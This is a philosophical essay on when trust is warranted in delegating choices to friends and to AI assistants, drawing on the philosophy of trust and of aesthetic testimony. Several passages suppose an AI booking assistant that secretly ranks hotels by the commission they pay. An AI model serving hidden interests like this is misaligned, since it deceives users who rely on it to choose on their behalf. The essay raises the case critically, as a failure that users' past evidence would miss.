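# Warranted trust in AI recommendations when decisions are delegated

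## What it means to hand over a choice

Delegating a decision means either adopting another party's recommendation without examining it or letting that party act for you. People have long done this with friends, doctors and critics, and they now do it with AI systems too. In *Trust*, Thomas Simpson (2023) calls trust an "agency multiplier", because a person who trusts well gets far more done than they could alone with the same effort. But delegating also exposes you to the other party's errors and to its preferences, which may be nothing like your own.

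Two ordinary cases show most of the difficulties of handing over a choice. In the first, a friend who knows the restaurant orders dinner for both of you while you park the car. In the second, you ask an AI assistant for a week somewhere warm in May, and it plans and books the trip. The assistant is a language model with access to web search, your calendar and your bank card. Your friend has seen what you eat for years, shares the meal and will hear your complaints if the food is bad. The assistant has a few lines of instruction and perhaps some stored preferences, and it settles dozens of linked details you never thought to mention, such as the airport, the neighbourhood and how early the return flight leaves.

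### Advice, adoption and action

Suppose your friend recommends the lamb at a restaurant, but you read the menu and order a stew you like better. You have weighed her advice without delegating the choice. You may still have relied on her more than you noticed, since you are less likely to consider a dish she never mentioned. This effect is larger when an assistant helps you choose a holiday, because one that shows you three hotels has already discarded several hundred.

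If you tell a dining companion that you will have whatever she thinks best, you adopt her recommendation without examining it. You still order from the waiter yourself, just as a traveller who accepts an itinerary still presses the button to book it, so you keep a veto. But you can only use it on errors you notice at a glance. You might reject a flight to the wrong Birmingham, but you won't reject a hotel for being slightly worse for you than four others.

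When a friend orders for you while you are outside, or an AI assistant pays for a booking, you can't reject the choice before it takes effect. You can only try to undo it afterwards, by sending the dish back or cancelling the room, if the terms allow it. Actions also limit later choices in a way that recommendations do not, because a non-refundable flight fixes the dates for everything booked after it.

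A person delegates a choice by adopting a recommendation without examining it or by letting the other party act, but not by weighing advice. A traveler can be right to adopt an assistant's itinerary but wrong to give it a payment card, because letting it book adds new ways to fail, such as misreading the cancellation terms or using a fraudulent booking page.

### Trust and mere reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation between a truster, a trusted party and a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives several versions, including Russell Hardin's "A trusts B to do X". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, you might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after your daughter. A minority think that simply trusting a person is more basic, since an infant trusts its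 mother without any task in mind. The three-part form is more useful for delegated choices, because a friend who is excellent at choosing from a menu may be terrible with money, and an assistant that dependably finds cheap flights may be poor at picking neighbourhoods.

Reliance involves less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no sense that it owes you anything. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which revived the subject in moral philosophy, illustrates the difference with Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trusting, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She explained this by saying that a truster depends on the other person's good will, and so is vulnerable to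 its limits.

Two later philosophers kept the contrast between trust and mere reliance but explained it differently. Richard Holton explained it by the truster's stance. In a 1994 passage quoted in C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust and Sincerity in Art* (2021), he says that to trust someone is to rely on them with "a readiness to feel betrayal" if they fail you, and gratitude if they come through. Katherine Hawley explained it by commitment. It would be absurd to feel betrayed when a shelf gives way under a vase, because a shelf has no commitments. On her account, you trust someone to do something when you believe she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to meet it. You distrust her when you believe she has the commitment but don't rely on her to meet it. If you don't believe she has a commitment, you neither trust nor distrust her to do it.

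Hawley's version distinguishes the dinner cases. If you copy the order of a stranger at the next table, you rely on his taste, but you have no complaint if the dish is awful. A friend who says "leave the ordering to me" has made a commitment to you. Hawley's account also explains a case that is difficult for accounts based on good will, which Nguyen takes from Onora O'Neill. In this case, a patient can trust a doctor who finds him irritating, because the doctor has taken an oath.

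Betrayal is a strong word for a dull meal, though. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most of the literature has ignored Baier's middle term, being let down, and the dinner example shows why she needed it. A friend lets you down if she orders carelessly, but betrays you if she orders the most expensive bottle because the restaurant pays her a commission. The betrayal is a failure of sincerity, meaning that she did not choose on the merits.

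The holiday is harder to classify. Nguyen observes that a shelf is not to blame for collapsing, but Ikea might be if it had implied that the shelf could bear the load. Similarly, a traveller could rely on the software and trust the company that advertised it, whether or not an AI can itself be an object of trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that, past some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain people, the less you trust them. Not every precaution has this effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance with one who secretly drives behind. Insurance limits the damage if something goes wrong and doesn't reduce the trust, whereas following the car is an attempt to prevent it from going wrong and seems to replace the trust. When an AI books travel, refundable tickets are like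 the insurance, while rereading every booking before it goes through is like following the car and also uses up most of the time that delegating was meant to save.

Simpson doubts that trust is any single attitude, and calls the search for one misguided. Understanding delegation doesn't require one, since it is enough to treat trust as reliance plus some further attitude, such as readiness to feel betrayed or a settled refusal to keep checking. The refusal to check matters most in practice, because it lets a bad choice through.

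### When trust is warranted

Trust is an attitude toward another party, and trustworthiness is whatever about that party makes trusting it turn out well for the right reasons. Every account of trustworthiness includes competence and some willingness to do what the truster is counting on. Philosophers disagree about whether the motive behind that willingness matters.

"Warranted" has two senses in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a party that really is trustworthy. Either can occur without the other, since a careful person can be fooled and a careless one can trust the right party by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) links the two by counting a person's trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that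 changing what the model can do would change the trust. Warranted trust is therefore trust that the party merits and that rests on evidence that would have been different if the party had not merited it.

A table of the possible situations shows how much this asks for.

| | You trust the assistant | You do not trust the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **It is trustworthy** | Your trust has landed in the right place, and the holiday will probably go well. | You spend three evenings comparing flights for no good reason. |
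| **It is not trustworthy** | You are exposed, though the holiday may still go well. | You have avoided a risk. |

One good holiday is only weak evidence that the assistant behind it was trustworthy. Suppose that seven in ten assistants are trustworthy, and that a trustworthy one produces a good holiday nine times in ten and an untrustworthy one six times in ten. Someone who lets a random assistant choose will have a good holiday 81 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6). After one good holiday, the probability that the assistant was trustworthy rises from 70 per cent to about 78 per cent (0.63 / 0.81).

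Now suppose the assistant was trustworthy. The person who trusts every system is in the top left cell, but the trust is still unwarranted, because they would have trusted the other three assistants too. For this person, the probability of trusting is 1 whether the system is good or bad. In J. Adam Carter's theory of trust, as set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this trust was successful but not competent. Carter calls trust "apt" only when it succeeds because of the truster's competence at trusting. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise says that appropriate trust in AI need not be warranted, although warranted trust will mostly be appropriate.

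The causal test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* is easier to pass than it looks, because trust passes if some change in the model's capability could change it. Almost any traveller would stop trusting an assistant that booked hotels in the wrong country, but the same traveller might never notice one that ranked hotels by the commission they paid. So it seems better to ask which failures the evidence behind the trust would have revealed. A traveller's trust in an assistant can be warranted for booking valid tickets but not for choosing good hotels, even on the same trip.

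Overtrust is trusting a party more than the evidence about it supports, and undertrust is trusting it less. Because the standard is the evidence rather than the outcome, a traveller who studies a long clean record and then gets the one bad result has been unlucky but has not overtrusted. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, users tend to drift towards misuse or disuse when their trust in an AI system is not justified by its trustworthiness. Users also lose out through disuse, but the loss is harder to see because people don't complain about a good holiday they never had.

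Simpson's main thesis is that trust should *normally* follow the evidence, but people can have reasons to trust each other beyond it. For example, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, because they hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible. That reason hardly applies to a booking assistant.

### Facts and values

Someone who chooses for you can get the facts wrong. The friend may not know that the kitchen has run out of lamb, or that you are allergic to shellfish; the assistant may use last year's ferry timetable. They can also know all the facts and still choose wrongly, because they rank the options differently than you would. A party's evaluative perspective is how it tells better options from worse, including what it notices and how it weighs what it notices. Good will doesn't ensure that the chooser has the facts right or shares your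 evaluative perspective. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way by taking on more than the parents entrusted to him.

Yonatan Shemmer (2025) argues in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People* that no instructions can be full enough to remove the question of value. In his example, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package to the Clarkes at 39 Marlborough Road. The road may be closed, the Clarkes may have moved to Dubai, or a trembling child may open the door and say that her parents never came home. A catch-all rule such as "if in doubt, bring it back" can also fail, since someone might have attached a time bomb to the package. At some point Deedee has to use her own judgment.

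Shemmer compares five standards for such moments. Deedee might do anything she likes, finish the task as best she can, do what morality requires, maximise Limor's well-being, or do what Limor would have wanted done in pursuit of Limor's aim had she foreseen the situation. He defends a refined version of the last standard against the objections that it asks too much of the person trusted and that it binds her to the truster's irrationality. The last two standards can diverge, as in the dinner example. A friend who is worried about your cholesterol and maximises your well-being orders you the salad, while one who follows Shemmer's standard orders the lamb, even though the two may agree on every fact about lamb.

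Shemmer stipulates that the person trusted cannot get in touch to ask questions. An AI assistant usually can, and asking helps when the choice is large and the options are few. But each question returns part of the decision to you, and the assistant must first decide which matters you would want to be asked about, which requires a judgment about what you value.

How much a delegated choice depends on values varies by domain. Someone who asks for the cheapest direct flight on 4 May has already supplied the standard, so two honest searchers with the same data will return the same answer. Someone who asks for a charming hotel has supplied almost no standard. Two travellers can disagree about whether a hotel is charming or cramped without either being mistaken, so better data would not settle the matter. Facts settle even less in personal decisions. A well-informed adviser can tell you what a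 job pays and how long the commute is, but the decision may depend on how much you mind living far from your sister.

This changes what counts as evidence. If an assistant has booked valid tickets and described hotels accurately for other customers, that is evidence it will do the same for you, because the standard is the same for everyone. Their satisfaction with its choices is evidence only to the extent that their tastes resemble yours. People seem to know this about art. Nguyen notes that we choose our experts partly by whether their tastes agree with our own and can extend them. It is harder to test an assistant's choice of holiday this way, because you take one trip and never see the ones it passed over.

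## Philosophical arguments about letting a friend choose for you

If two people can rank the same hotels differently without either being mistaken, why should one person's opinion of what is good carry any weight with the other? Philosophers of art discuss this as the problem of aesthetic testimony, meaning one person telling another that something is beautiful, moving, dull or well made. Their examples are mostly paintings and records, but the arguments are also relevant to letting a friend order your dinner.

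### Taking someone's word about beauty

Suppose an art teacher tells you that Van Gogh's *Irises*, which you have never seen, is extraordinarily beautiful. Nguyen (2017), in *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, observes that something seems to go wrong if you adopt this belief and repeat it as your own. You seem to need to see the painting before you can say outright that it is beautiful, though you could say that it is probably beautiful or that you expect to like it. Factual claims don't seem to require this. You could accept on the teacher's word that the canvas has spots of unmixed purple, just as you can believe a mechanic who says that your car needs a new muffler.

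Yet people don't object when you pick a film because a friend loved it. Pessimists about aesthetic testimony, who think it illegitimate to base an aesthetic belief on someone else's word, have to explain why this choice is acceptable. Optimists, who think it is legitimate to form aesthetic beliefs this way, have to explain away the discomfort about the painting.

Robert Hopkins, a pessimist whose view Nguyen summarises, proposes a norm that usually forbids us to use aesthetic testimony, whether or not it is reliable. He makes an exception when you have to pick a film and have nothing of your own to go on, but the norm applies again once you have seen the film. On this view, if you found *Requiem for a Dream* manipulative, your friend's passion for it no longer counts. In arithmetic, by contrast, if a friend gets a different answer to the same sum, you have a reason to check your work.

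Aaron Meskin, on the optimist side, suggests that our discomfort about the painting has a practical source, since reliable aesthetic experts are harder to find than reliable mechanics. He also suggests that pessimists could explain the film case by saying that your friend's recommendation tells you only that you are likely to enjoy the film, which is a fact about your psychology, not a judgment of the film's merit.

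Someone who just wants a good dinner could accept any of these views. Hopkins permits you to act on your friend's word because you haven't tasted the food, and Meskin permits it if the friend is reliable. Treating the friend's choice as a prediction of your enjoyment seems to fit dinner especially well, since you mostly want to enjoy it.

Nguyen thinks these explanations fail for other common choices. In one of his cases, a parent hears nothing worthwhile in rap, however many albums the child plays. Roger, a friend who teaches music theory and listens sensitively to all kinds of music, says that rap is complicated and musically valuable, so the parent pays for rap classes. Hopkins's exception doesn't cover this case, because the parent has listened and formed a view but acts on Roger's instead. A prediction of enjoyment doesn't explain the choice either, because the parent already knew that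 the child loved rap and asked Roger whether it was worth learning.

Nguyen argues that acting on aesthetic testimony can be unacceptable even if we don't assert it. In his example, a very rich man hangs a Turner in his bedroom for the rest of his life because art historians have assured him that it is beautiful. He has studied it for a long time, felt nothing and given up hope of ever feeling anything. He asserts nothing to anyone, but what he does still seems ridiculous, although nobody would mind if a museum hung the same painting on the same advice. Nguyen explains this by proposing that we accept testimony that a work *merits* being found beautiful, but not testimony that it *is* beautiful.

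Choosing a dinner is more like the bedroom case than the museum case, because you have to eat it yourself. You can reasonably order the lamb because your friend says it is excellent. But if you keep ordering it for ten years without liking it, because she still says so, you are in the same position as the man with the Turner.

### Trust as a reason to try something

A friend can save you time by picking what you would have picked anyway, but Nguyen is more interested in friends who pick things you can't yet appreciate. *Trust and Sincerity in Art* defines difficult art as art that takes significant effort to appreciate and shows little sign of its value early on. John Coltrane's late free jazz, for example, sounds like random noise to a newcomer. Nobody has time to study everything that sounds like noise, so the newcomer has a good reason to give up on it.

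Someone new to a kind of music can't hear its value, so the music can't give them a reason to keep listening, but another person can. Nguyen listens to late Coltrane because he loved early Coltrane, and he keeps listening to Ornette Coleman partly because Coltrane admired Coleman. On this view, someone who dismisses all rap after a quick listen, even though sensitive listeners vouch for it, has mainly failed to trust people he should trust.

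Letting a friend choose for you can enlarge your taste in a way that ordinary advice can't. If you judge every suggestion by your present taste before acting on it, you will reject the ones that would have enlarged it. But delegating also exposes you to new risks. Nguyen lists excruciating films, miserable dinners and wasted energy among them, and adds that bad guidance might deform your taste in the long run.

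### Competence, steadfastness and sincerity

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of trust in aesthetic matters by the commitment each relies on. When you trust someone's competence, you rely on a commitment to produce or pick something good, so a bad film breaks that trust. When you trust someone's steadfastness, you rely on a commitment to a particular sensibility. A folk musician who falls in love with drum machines breaks that trust, even if the new music is wonderful. When you trust someone's sincerity, you rely on a commitment to act for aesthetic reasons. An artist breaks that trust by selling out, but not by trying a wild experiment that fails.

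Nguyen uses a test from the philosopher Dominic Lopes for whether someone acts for aesthetic reasons. They do if they would have acted differently had they judged the aesthetic value differently. A painter who places a line wherever lines sell best on eBay fails this test. A painter who makes the picture as good as possible to earn more money passes, because a different view of what was good would have led to a different picture. So a salaried restaurant critic can be sincere, while an unpaid friend who recommends whichever novels make her seem classy is insincere.

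Nguyen distinguishes weak sincerity from strong sincerity. He imagines a head curator who is sensitive to many eras of art but has no feeling for Rococo. She fills the Rococo room by asking specialists what is good. She is weakly sincere because she acts on aesthetic considerations that she accepts. To be strongly sincere, she would have to grasp those considerations for herself. We seem to expect strong sincerity from novelists, solo musicians and the friends we argue with about films, but only weak sincerity from curators, actors and orchestra players. Nguyen suggests that weak sincerity usually depends on someone else's strong sincerity further along the chain of advice.

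The difference matters if your friend has never eaten at the restaurant and orders from a critic's list of its best dishes. She is weakly sincere, and that may be fine if you asked her because she knows which critics to read. But if you asked because her taste resembles yours, she has used the critic's taste instead without telling you, and what you know about hers is no longer relevant.

None of these commitments includes caring about you. Nguyen wants Coltrane mostly to forget about the audience and play, because an artist who tries too hard to please is pandering. He thinks he could trust even a narcissist to be true to himself. Nguyen contrasts this with Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person responds to the fact that others are counting on her.

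A friend who orders your dinner in that spirit might serve you sea urchin. Nguyen does allow for other commitments. A friend who promises a mixtape to lift you out of a bad mood, for example, takes on a duty to respond to your tastes and needs. Ordering dinner is more like making the mixtape than the album. For delegated choices, then, sincerity has to mean judging the options by how good they are *for you*. This creates a tension for the friend that Coltrane doesn't face. If she ignores your tastes, you may go hungry, but if she is too cautious, you will eat what you always eat and gain nothing from her better knowledge of the menu.

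### Discovering a shared taste

Nguyen asks why we should want sincerity when we could just ask people to get it right. Part of his answer is that creative work is unpredictable, so an artist committed above all to succeeding would have reason to repeat what had worked before rather than try something original. Similarly, a friend who is terrified of being blamed for the meal orders a safe dish like roast chicken.

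The other part is about what we learn from agreeing. Nguyen finds it something of a miracle when he meets another person who loves Thelonious Monk's strange version of "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". The agreement is exciting because they each came to love it independently, so it reveals a likeness between them. Everyone in America drives on the right, but that reveals only that they wanted to avoid collisions. If you changed your taste to match a friend's, she would learn little more than that you were cooperative.

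Nguyen uses this to explain why such discoveries are valuable, but it also has a consequence for evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new acquaintance shares your taste in films. Someone who shares it will agree with you about a given film 80 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't, 50 per cent. If you agree about five films in a row, the odds of a shared taste go up by a factor of about 10.5 (1.6 to the fifth power), and the probability rises to about 82 per cent.

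Now suppose that your acquaintance wants to be liked and agrees with whatever you say. She would have agreed with you five times whether or not she shares your taste, so the probability that she does stays at 30 per cent. Suppose instead that she flatters you about half the films and is honest about the rest. She would then agree 90 per cent of the time if she shares your taste and 75 per cent of the time if she doesn't, so five agreements raise the probability to only about 52 per cent. Her flattery may never have led you to a bad film, but it has weakened your grounds for letting her choose the next one.

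Nguyen says he is describing a fairly local practice, that of recent Western art and its descendants. Where people value a tradition, as in the community around traditional Japanese cuisine, he expects stronger commitments to competence and steadfastness. A diner can let a chef in that tradition choose the whole meal if the chef is good and will stay within a style the diner already loves, even if the diner hasn't discovered that they are kindred spirits.

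### When the trust runs both ways

A reader can trust a critic who has never heard of her, but friends also act on each other's taste. Nguyen describes friends who have a long history of listening to music with him but refuse to give Kanye West a chance, however much he gushes. He thinks they should trust him, and he says that people feel hurt when others mistrust their recommendations if they think those recommendations have earned trust.

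Nguyen is hurt because his friends, after benefiting from his judgment for years, have refused to treat it as worth an hour of their time by listening to the album he recommended. Someone who gave the album several honest listens and hated it would not have refused him in this way. The hurt would be puzzling if a recommendation were only information, since a meteorologist isn't hurt when you leave your umbrella at home.

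If a friend is hurt when you refuse her recommendation, that shows only that she feels entitled to your trust, not that the recommendation is good. She may also be hurt if you accept it and dislike it, which gives you a reason to pretend. Such flattery leaves her with a false picture of what you like. Mutual trust seems to improve choices only between people who can tell each other when a recommendation was bad, but between them it can help a lot. A friend who has watched the films you picked and argued with you about them afterwards knows things about your taste that no critic does.

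The philosopher Daniel Koltonski (2016) goes further in *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body*, arguing that friendship sometimes gives you a duty to let a friend's judgment decide even when you think it mistaken. In his central example, Clara is about to audition for the part of Blanche DuBois and asks her friend Rosa to spend the weekend helping her rehearse. Rosa finds such work tedious, and she thinks that Clara already knows the part thoroughly and that more practice could leave her overprepared. Koltonski argues that Rosa should help anyway, and that her reason should be Clara's judgment that she needs the help.

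Koltonski calls this practical deference. Rosa treats Clara's judgment as settling what to do because it is Clara's. She doesn't have to believe that Clara is better placed to know, which would be epistemic deference. For Koltonski, a duty to defer in this way arises only if the end at stake belongs primarily to one friend and that friend's judgment is reasonable, meaning that flaws in her deliberation do not explain the disagreement.

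Koltonski considers two other approaches Rosa could take and finds both condescending. Rosa could humour Clara to avoid a quarrel, but Koltonski argues that humouring is for people who are being unreasonable, and Clara isn't. Rosa could also weigh everything that matters to Clara, including Clara's interest in making her own choices, and help if that interest outweighs the rest. Rosa's assessment of Clara's interests would then decide the matter, even though Clara has already made a reasonable assessment of her own.

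Koltonski extends the duty to hard moral cases. In one, Carl, a cook, is holding a large fork when an angry colleague runs onto it and dies. The local police are corrupt and will almost certainly have Carl convicted of murder. He and his friend Dave reasonably disagree about whether they may hide the body. Koltonski argues that Dave should go along with Carl's judgment either way, provided that Dave has good reason to trust that Carl cares about him and is committed to acting morally. Dave would no longer have this duty if the police were likely to take him for an accomplice, because his own life would then be at stake too.

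Many readers will resist the example about the body. The audition example is more persuasive, but it doesn't directly support letting a friend choose *for you*. Clara decides because the audition is hers. By the same reasoning, a friend who orders your dinner should defer to your view of what to eat, much as Shemmer's standard requires. Koltonski's argument implies that you should accept your friend's choice of restaurant when it is her birthday.

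Koltonski's reply to one objection is more useful here. The objection is that Rosa loses the ability to look after her own ends if she simply finds herself bound to defer. Koltonski answers that deciding for yourself is valuable partly because it protects your interests, and that between close friends the relationship provides this protection. Rosa can trust that Clara considered Rosa's weekend too before asking, and that Clara would defer to her in a similar case. If Clara never did, Rosa would have reason to doubt both her care and her trust. This reasoning depends on what the friend is like and hardly at all on whose end is at stake, so it seems to apply to the dinner case too. Koltonski concedes that the friendship does not protect against honest mistakes.

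### Where past agreement gives out

People usually let a friend choose for them because her earlier choices were good. *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, by Nguyen, describes a filmgoer named Kate who has seen many Quentin Tarantino films and so declares *The Hateful Eight* clever, perverse and postmodern without having watched it. Nguyen thinks she has overreached, since she lacks direct experience of the film. Her conclusion could still be sensible as a prediction, though, and a prediction is enough for picking a film for the evening. Relying on a friend's record involves the same kind of inference, but from the friend's past choices instead of a director's past films. The inference is reliable only to the extent that the new choice resembles the earlier ones.

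The resemblance between you and your friend can fail because your friend changes. Lester Bangs, an early punk critic and one of the genre's fiercest loyalists, wrote in his later years of his great love for the disco and prog-rock sounds of Roxy Music. As Nguyen points out, sincere critics often change like this, and sincerity encourages it. A reader who followed Bangs for the punk would have had no reason to feel betrayed, but would have needed another critic.

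Your friend may also have agreed with you for different reasons. If you both love the same ten films, you for the dialogue and she for the photography, the difference will show up only when she picks a beautifully shot film with no dialogue. Nguyen imagines a more specific shared taste, in which two people love the same odd, jarring tempo shifts in the same music. That agreement is better evidence about new cases because it concerns what each of them notices.

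Another question is whether the friend should share your judgments of quality or your likes. In *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy*, Irene Martínez Marín describes people who judge a reality show such as *Love Island* to be poor and like it anyway. You and your friend might agree about every film's merits and still want to watch different films.

Even a friend whose taste really is like yours can leave you worse off than you realise. Nguyen warns that people who pick experts whose taste agrees with their own can end up in an aesthetic echo chamber. He imagines a listener who grew up with European classical music and comes across a difficult piece of hip hop. It sounds bad to him because he lacks the way of listening that hip hop requires. He trusts people whose taste he recognises as good, so they love classical music too. They direct him to more of it, his ear for it improves, and hip hop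 becomes even harder for him to follow, though nothing he does looks careless. Nguyen adds that the danger is greater when the musical divide follows a social one, such as race, where people already give too little credence to those on the other side.

Whether this happens depends a great deal on whom the listener knows. If some of his friends care about both kinds of music, he can learn to trust them on Schubert and then follow their advice on hip hop. Roger was such a friend to the parent who paid for rap classes. But Roger is valuable to the parent because he hears something the parent can't, so their past agreement about music can't show that he is right about rap. The parent has to assume that a good ear for some kinds of music goes with a good ear for others. That seems plausible, but a similar assumption would be much less plausible if Roger recommended wine.

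Trust in a friend who knows more than you also makes it hard to tell when she is wrong. If you dislike the album she chose, it may be bad, or you may not have listened enough. If you always settle on the second explanation, you can never discover that she has poor taste, so your trust isn't warranted even if her taste happens to be superb. Nguyen's argument justifies a serious but not endless effort to appreciate the album, as his own example of the Turner shows. If the album still disappoints you after a few fair attempts, that ought to count at least a little against the friend who recommended it.

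A friend's influence can also hide her mistakes. Nguyen says he used to eat TV dinners and fast food quite happily, until a trip with a more worldly friend changed what he liked. Back in his small town, he no longer liked the burgers and enjoyed fewer meals. He thinks the change was still an improvement because he had learned something, and he may well be right. But once a friend has helped form your taste, your satisfaction with her choices is partly a result of her influence, so it is weaker evidence that she understood you in the first place.

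### The objection from autonomy

Even if your friend chooses very well, you might worry that you are no longer living your own aesthetic life. Nguyen illustrates this worry with a museum visitor named Brandon. Brandon looks at the paintings included in the audio tour, finds each detail it mentions, and accepts its verdict once he has seen the relevant qualities for himself. He never looks for anything else or forms a view without such guidance, in a museum or anywhere else. His judgments are accurate, and he has direct experience of every painting he judges. Nguyen still thinks he is missing something important, and that Kate is doing much better, even though she makes rash claims about films she hasn't seen.

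Brandon lacks what Nguyen calls direct autonomy, reaching a judgment through your own faculties without using testimony. In science we ask only for what Nguyen calls indirect autonomy, so a patient can accept a doctor's conclusion as long as she has her own reasons for trusting the doctor. He explains the difference by the purpose of each activity. In medicine we mostly want the right answer. In appreciating art we also aim for the right answer, but the value is mainly in looking, comparing and rethinking along the way, so deferring about art is like looking up the solution to a puzzle. Nguyen compares appreciating art to playing a game for the sake of the struggle. He and his wife both try to win at board games, but neither secretly reads strategy guides, because a lopsided match would be dull.

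This explanation provides most of a reply. If engagement is what matters, then it matters whether a friend's word starts it or ends it. Settling an argument about the anime film *Paprika* by citing the 83 per cent of critics on Rotten Tomatoes who liked it ends the conversation, while reading a good critic and then watching the film again leads to more engagement. A friend who picks tonight's film still leaves you to do all the watching and all the arguing about it afterwards.

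The reply is less convincing when the friend chooses regularly, because Nguyen also holds that choosing where to direct your attention is part of what makes engagement good. Someone whose friend picks every film for years has given up some of that choice, although far less than Brandon has.

Martínez Marín distinguishes three kinds of aesthetic autonomy, which helps to show what you lose when a friend chooses for you. Experiential autonomy is judging something from your own experience. You keep it when your friend chooses a film, because you still see the film. Competence-based autonomy is grasping for yourself *why* the film is good or bad. You can keep that too, if you think about the film instead of borrowing your friend's opinion. Martínez Marín cites Alison Hills, who says that you should trust even an exceptional critic only until you can judge new cases by yourself.

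Personal autonomy, which means recognising your aesthetic responses as expressions of who you are, is the most at risk of the three. Martínez Marín borrows Madeleine Ransom's figure of the aesthetic "sheep", who adopts the prevailing taste without much thought. A person could adopt a single friend's taste in the same way. But Martínez Marín also insists that friends, mentors and experts shape and refine everyone's taste. On that view, getting your love of jazz from a friend would threaten your autonomy only if you had never asked yourself whether you loved it.

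A person's autonomy also matters to other people. In a note on science, Nguyen reports Finnur Dellsén's argument that a consensus of experts is worth following only if the experts reasoned independently. Something similar must hold among friends. If everyone in a group follows the others' recommendations, their agreement about a restaurant is no better evidence of its quality than the opinion of whoever went there first.

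### Conditions for letting a friend choose

The choice has to be one that somebody else can make without defeating its purpose. Koltonski takes from Joseph Raz the idea of an agency goal, an end that others can help you reach but can't reach for you. If your brother wants to write a novel, you can read his drafts, but you can't write it for him. Choosing dinner isn't an agency goal for most people, but it might be for someone who loves poring over a menu, who would then lose something even if a friend ordered perfectly.

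Your friend also has to choose on the merits, with you in mind, and tell you when she is relying on somebody else's judgment. Your evidence that her taste suits yours should come from opinions you each formed separately about things reasonably like the one she is now choosing. If you want her to choose something new to you, you won't have that evidence, so you need another reason to think she knows the subject. You also need to be willing to change your mind after a few honest failures.

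A newspaper critic who has never met you could satisfy nearly all of these conditions when recommending a film, and you might see it on the critic's word alone. Mutual trust becomes more important as the choice gets more expensive and harder to check. If someone else were choosing the flat you are going to live in, you would want that person to be a friend, because you would depend on them to notice where your interests are at risk and to give them weight.

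## Philosophical arguments about deferring to an AI

An AI assistant can search hotels much faster than a friend can, but it has never stayed in one, and you have no shared experiences with it from which to judge its taste. Philosophers disagree about whether you can trust such a system or only rely on it, how much of your own thinking its answers should replace, and whether accurate answers would be enough when a choice depends on what you care about.

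### Trusting an AI or only relying on it

Baier thought trust depends on the other party's good will, and Hawley thought it depends on a commitment. If either is right, an AI assistant looks more like a shelf, which we can only rely on, than like a friend, whom we can trust. It is far from clear that a language model wishes you well, or that it commits itself to anything when it writes "I'll take care of your booking". On these accounts, travellers who say they trust the assistant only rely on it.

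Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts that people trust each other in the ways Baier and Hawley describe, but argues for another form of trust, which we can also have towards objects. An experienced climber gives no thought to the rope. A beginner relies on the same rope just as much and may know that modern ropes practically never break, but worries about it all the way up. Nguyen says that only the experienced climber *trusts* the rope. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it.

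The climber is disposed both to accept immediately that the rope will hold and to brush aside questions about whether to accept it. Evidence can still reopen the matter, but it has to be stronger than what would ordinarily count against believing that the rope will hold. Nguyen compares this to forming an intention. Once you have decided where to eat tonight, you don't reconsider because your bank balance is slightly lower than you thought, but you do if the restaurant catches fire. People have limited attention, so they need to treat some matters as settled, and trust lets them rely on things outside themselves in the same way. For example, Nguyen and his wife share a shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop simply buys everything on it.

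Philosophers since Baier have treated the possibility of betrayal as what distinguishes trust from mere reliance. This seems to rule out trusting objects, since it seems absurd to say that a rope betrayed you. Nguyen replies that people do talk this way about objects. After an earthquake, some say that the ground betrayed them, even though they still rely on it because they have nowhere else to stand. He thinks we feel betrayed by things we have made part of our own functioning, the way our memory is. This would explain why a collapsing shelf merely annoys him, while he reacts much more sharply when his car's steering fails or his phone starts scrolling at random. He doesn't claim that the ground deserves moral blame. To critics who say that the talk of betrayal is a metaphor, he answers that people must have some reason for choosing that metaphor.

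Nguyen's account fits AI assistants fairly well. A traveller who goes to the airport when the assistant tells her to, without looking at the ticket, has the same attitude towards it that Nguyen has towards his calendar. But the account explains what this trust is, not when it is warranted. Nguyen describes how the climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off just above their last anchor again and again until falling bores them. Each jump tests the rope, because the climber would notice if it broke. A traveller can get bored in the same way after twenty successful bookings and stop checking. But those bookings would have gone through even if the assistant ranked hotels by commission, so they give her no evidence about whether it does.

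### The company behind the assistant

As in the Ikea example, a traveller might rely on the software and trust the company behind it. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Nguyen discusses, similarly suggests that we hold designers to account when the objects they design fail us.

Nguyen thinks trust in an AI system can't just be trust in its builders. The people who build machine learning systems often don't understand how they work inside, so confidence in the builders' intentions isn't enough to predict how a system will behave. An object's history also matters. A climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to it, however well-meaning the manufacturer was. Likewise, an assistant may have stored the wrong preferences from a trip you took with your in-laws, or may now use a booking site its developer never tested.

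Still, the developer decides what to train the assistant for, whether hotels can pay for a better position, and when to replace the model. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a conceptual report led by Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, which itself develops such systems, therefore considers users' trust in developers as well as in assistants. It distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that the assistant can do its job, from alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant and the company behind it will act in line with the user's interests and values.

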